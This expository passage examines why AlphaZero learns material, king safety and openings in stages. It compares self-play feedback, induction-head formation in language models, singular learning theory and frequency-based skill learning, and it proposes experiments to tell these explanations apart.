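By step 2,000, AlphaZero's evaluation had begun to follow material, but it gave mobility, king safety and threats substantial weight only from about step 32,000. McGrath and colleagues call piece value a "keystone concept". In the sequence they describe, the network learns piece values first, picks up basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refines it over hundreds of thousands of steps. They did not test what causes this order. The training games could cause it, since they improve along with the network. It could also come from how networks assemble circuits, how complex the concepts are, or how often each concept matters.

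### A loop between search and training games

At the start of training, the value head rates all positions about the same, so the search doesn't favor taking an undefended queen unless a simulation happens to reach checkmate. Both sides give pieces away, and the results are close to random. But a side with more pieces reaches checkmate by chance a little more often, and over thousands of games the value head learns this weak link between material and winning.

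Once the value head has learned that material matters, it can guide the search. When Black leaves a queen undefended, a simulation that captures it reaches a position that the value head rates higher. The search settles on the capture, and training moves the prior towards it. The program starts to take undefended queens and then to protect its own, because the search also finds the opponent's captures. Material then stays level for longer, and the side with the safer king wins more often. The value head can learn about king safety from these games, which it could hardly do from the earlier ones. A better value head then improves the search again.

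A rough calculation gives the number of games this account requires. If a typical advantage in king safety shifts the outcome of a game by e, and everything else, mostly blunders, adds random variation with standard deviation s, then estimating e to within a tenth of its size takes about (10s/e)² games. The values of e and s below are invented, and the last column uses the 2017 run's pace of about 63 games a step.

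| Players | e | s | Games needed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder often and rarely attack the king | 0.1 | 5 | 250,000 | about 4,000 |
| Blunder often but do attack the king | 1 | 5 | 2,500 | about 40 |
| Rarely blunder and do attack the king | 1 | 1 | 100 | about 2 |

A real network also has to build the feature, so it would take longer. Even so, noise from blunders delays learning only slightly in this example. The loop can explain a delay of thousands of steps if an exposed king hardly affected the results of early games.

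Game results are also scarce. Each move supplies a search distribution for training the policy head, but a whole game supplies only one result for training the value head. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), this scarcity can slow the value head's learning, which in turn slows improvement in play.

Plaat describes self-play as a natural curriculum that orders examples from easy to hard. Some engineers now adjust their programs to this progression. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program with a buffer of training positions that grew from 600,000 towards 20 million. The small early buffer lets new games quickly replace the weakest ones.

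Experiments that change the training games also suggest that the self-play loop limits early learning. Near the start of a game, the search seldom reaches a finished position, so it cannot correct an untrained network's guesses. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) reports faster learning when training leaves out these uninformed examples and begins with the end of the game. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a similar method by Björnsson, who sped up training, especially early on, by starting self-play from late positions and gradually moving the start back towards the opening. If useful knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game, a program should develop its opening choices late, as AlphaZero did. But these experiments measured how fast the programs improved, not the order in which they learned concepts.

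The evidence from Hex is mixed. Lovering and colleagues found that the search used most concepts before the network encoded them, as the loop requires. But the network did not learn which cells are neighbours, the most obvious prerequisite in Hex, before it learned the patterns built from those cells. This is still consistent with the loop, because the search doesn't need the network to encode the board's layout.

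The loop can also undo knowledge. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Their largest network got better at evaluating early positions, then stopped improving and got worse, while it kept improving on late ones. They suspect that the correct values of early positions changed during training, because those values depend on how well both sides play the rest of the game. A position a few moves from the end keeps nearly the same value as the program improves.

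### The comparison with copying circuits

McGrath and colleagues compare the burst of opening knowledge with a sudden change in language models, when they learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, traced this change to components called induction heads.

A language model of this type processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and uses attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If "Ruy Lopez" has already appeared in a text and "Ruy" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Ruy" and makes "Lopez" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers, so a standard single-layer model can't do it. The head in the earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head can then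 search for a token that followed "Ruy".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a sign of how well it used what it had read. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) before the models had trained on 2.5 billion tokens and about 0.4 nats after 5 billion, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was perhaps 1–2% of training for large models. The training loss curve had its only bump there, a small one, and no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with it.

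The researchers then changed the architecture so that each token automatically carried some information about the one before it. This "smeared key" does the first head's job. With it, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. The evidence for large models is weaker because it consists mostly of changes that occurred together, and the researchers had only 15 checkpoints for those models. They acknowledge that something else, such as the network learning to combine its layers, might have caused both changes.

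Later work made the timing predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of passages per update (B) and the number of tokens per passage (C). They found that induction heads form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages brings the change forward to about 2,200 updates but delays it to 71 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. When passages had 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

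The formation of induction heads in language models resembles AlphaZero's learning in general shape. In both cases, a basic ability appears early, within a small share of training, and without a scheduled trigger. Induction heads form over one doubling of the training data. In AlphaZero, the rise of 1. e4 took about half a doubling of the step count, but the rise in the probe score for Stockfish's total evaluation took two to three doublings.

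It is much less clear that the causes are similar. A language model learns from text that doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a jump has to come from inside the network. AlphaZero learns from its own games, which change as it learns, so a jump could come from the games. Olsson and colleagues identified a specific circuit, removed it, and changed when it formed by supplying one of its parts. Nobody has done any of this for king safety or mobility across AlphaZero's training.

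Adding input planes that mark the squares each side attacks would be an easy way to test why AlphaZero's network learned king safety late. If the network first had to work out where the pieces can move, these planes should make it learn king safety earlier. If the delay came from the games it trained on, they should make little difference.

### Simple solutions before accurate ones

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers another reason for stages. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours have far more such settings than others. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the volume of settings near a solution whose error exceeds the solution's by less than some tolerance. Each time the tolerance halves, this volume shrinks by a factor of about 2^λ. A solution with a small λ loses less volume at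 each halving and counts as simple in this theory.

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting and updates it with each example. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the solution's average error. The first term grows faster than the second, so complexity dominates when there is little data and accuracy dominates when there is a lot. A simple, inaccurate solution gives way to a complex, accurate one when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

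If the solutions differ by 100 in λ and 0.01 in G, the learner rates them equally at about 117,000 examples. With 1% more data, it favours the accurate solution by about 40,000 to 1, if the formula's smaller terms are ignored. The theory therefore allows an abrupt change even when the data arrive steadily.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). Here G is regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best it could earn. They tested the theory on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 room. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere in the room in the other 60%. The reward was discounted by a factor of 0.98 a move, so reaching the cheese on the first move was worth 1 and reaching it on the 21st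 was worth 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

The agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, learned by strengthening moves that led to reward. It went through distinct strategies, keeping each for a long time and then changing quickly to the next. At first it moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest path. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

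Elliott and colleagues estimated λ for 25 networks trained from different seeds at this setting. It averaged 28.4 for the first strategy, 126.2 for the second and 328.7 for the third. Complexity therefore rose in steps as regret fell in steps, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". During the last strategy, λ declined gradually while behaviour hardly changed. They interpret this as the network moving to a simpler way of doing the same thing.

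The researchers picked this setting because it produced the most runs with both transitions. They also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 settings. When the discount was 0.99, which reduces the penalty for detours, and the cheese could be anywhere in the room in 60% or 70% of episodes, networks never adopted the corner-seeking strategy. They went directly from moving randomly up and left to the best strategy, so corner-seeking was not a necessary step.

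AlphaZero may have learned material first because it is the simplest concept that predicts results fairly well, even if king safety doesn't depend on it. The difference in piece counts is an exact weighted sum of the input, whereas king safety requires the network to work out which squares the pieces attack. This fits the order in which the concepts appeared in chess. In Hex, however, larger patterns did not clearly develop after smaller ones. This is weak evidence against learning in order of complexity because the checkpoints were widely spaced.

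There are also problems with applying the theory to AlphaZero. The room in the mouse experiment never changes, but AlphaZero's opponent improves throughout training. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their idealised learner and gradient descent is an open problem. The most direct test would be to estimate λ at AlphaZero's checkpoints and see whether it rises sharply between steps 16,000 and 64,000. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) did this for language models, but McGrath and colleagues did not for chess.

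### Common skills before rare ones

Perhaps a network first learns what appears most often in its training games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up pieces, and counted how often each board position appeared. The frequency of the nth most common position was proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With α = 1, the tenth most common position appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

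The rules of the game cause most of this pattern. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur far more often than later ones. Games of random moves and the opening moves of human chess games also roughly follow the law.

Neumann and Gros connect their result to a theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues. In that theory, a model's ability consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and the model learns them from most to least common. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, the nth most common has a frequency proportional to 1/n, and the model must see each skill the same number of times to learn it. It then learns the tenth skill after ten times as much training as the first. Its error is 87% of the starting value after it has learned one skill, 61% after ten, 31% after 100 and zero after all 1,000. The error falls fairly evenly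 with each tenfold increase in training, although the model learns each skill in a jump. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) adds that the combined curve is smooth only if there are many skills.

In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that the value head was most accurate on the most common positions. These were also the hardest positions, because more of the game lay ahead and a conventional solver needed exponentially more time for them. In this case frequency mattered more than difficulty. But the error rose smoothly from common to rare positions, without the sharp step that the theory predicts, probably because positions are not separate skills. Neumann and Gros mostly compared trained networks of different sizes, so their results give little direct evidence about the order in which a network learns.

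How often each position appears in training can affect how well a chess network performs. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on positions from human games. The networks solved more puzzles when the researchers sampled every position equally than when they sampled positions in proportion to how often people had reached them.

Frequency can set the order of learning only among skills for which the training targets already contain a useful signal. The starting position occurs in every game, yet AlphaZero's prior for White's first move stayed nearly uniform for 25,000 steps, because the search produced no useful signal about that move until the value head improved.

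The common rise near step 32,000 is also hard to explain by how often each concept occurs. The concepts that rise then include checks, captures of the queen and threats of mate, which are unlikely to be equally common. If a network needed to see each concept a fixed number of times, one that was ten times rarer would be learned ten times later. That gap is more than three doublings of the step count, so it would be visible even if the researchers probed only at doublings. Researchers could test this by counting how often each yes/no concept occurs in the self-play games and plotting the count against the step at which the concept's probe score rises.

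### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three changes to an ordinary AlphaZero run would help distinguish these accounts. One is to train a new network from the start on games from a program that already plays well, with that program's search distributions and game results as targets, so that the network no longer learns from its own games. Another is to keep self-play but sample positions with rare concepts, such as mate threats, ten times as often. The third is to add the input planes that mark attacked squares.

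| Explanation | Strong games from the start | Rare concepts sampled more often | Attacked squares in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | King safety comes much earlier, close to material | Little change | Little change |
| Missing circuit parts | Order stays the same | Little change | Concepts that depend on attacks come earlier |
| Simple solutions first | Order stays the same | Sampled concepts come earlier | Concepts that depend on attacks come earlier |
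| Common skills first | Order follows frequency in the new games | Sampled concepts come earlier | Little change |

Under singular learning theory, more frequent sampling of a concept leads to an earlier switch to a complex solution, because ignoring a common concept adds more to the loss. Estimating λ would further test this account, since λ should rise at each jump. The explanations could all be partly right, in which case the sizes of the shifts would matter more than their directions.

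These experiments would now be practical on a single machine. Braun trained his chess program from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It reached 3,251 Elo against a fixed version of Stockfish when it ran 100,000 searches a move. An ordinary run and the three altered ones, each with three seeds, would take the same machine about a month.

### Building a complex ability from useful parts

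The timeline supports the claim that a complex ability can be built from parts that are each useful. A crude sense of material already helps predict who will win, king safety adds to it, and opening knowledge improves play further. In matches between checkpoints, each version beat the one before it by a wide margin, so AlphaZero's play never got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The researchers trained probes for two planning concepts every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. The agent's representations of both concepts formed mostly early, but the probes' scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those for the finished agent. A rough plan was evidently useful enough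 to keep, and further training improved it.

But the parts don't all have to be useful on their own. An induction head can do nothing until another head supplies information about the previous token. Gradient descent can still build the pair, because random starting weights provide a weak version of each part. In the simplest case, an ability's strength is the product of two weights, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. If both start at 0.01, the ability takes as long to grow from 0.01% to 1% of full strength as from 1% to 50%, and as long again to reach 99%. So learning to combine parts that are useless alone involves a long period in which almost nothing seems to happen. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of neural networks, explains sudden gains in ability by S-shaped curves of this kind.

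The order in which abilities appear also doesn't show that later ones are built from earlier ones. The agent in the cheese experiment often learned to head for the corner before it learned to find the cheese, but under some settings it skipped that stage and still reached the best strategy. AlphaZero might likewise be able to learn king safety without first having a good sense of material.

One way to find out is to disrupt an early concept and see whether later ones are delayed. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a small network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They removed single examples from training for short periods, and found that the loss changed most when they removed an example during the stage where their measure gave it the most influence. An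 example could also help at one stage and hinder at another. For instance, a dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once it was separating mammals from birds.

Researchers could withhold all positions with unequal material between training steps 2,000 and 16,000, then continue training as usual. If king safety depends on a sense of material, the weight of king safety in the evaluation should start to grow thousands of steps later than in an ordinary run. A control run would need to withhold the same number of positions at random, to make sure that any delay came from the lack of positions with unequal material and not from less varied data.
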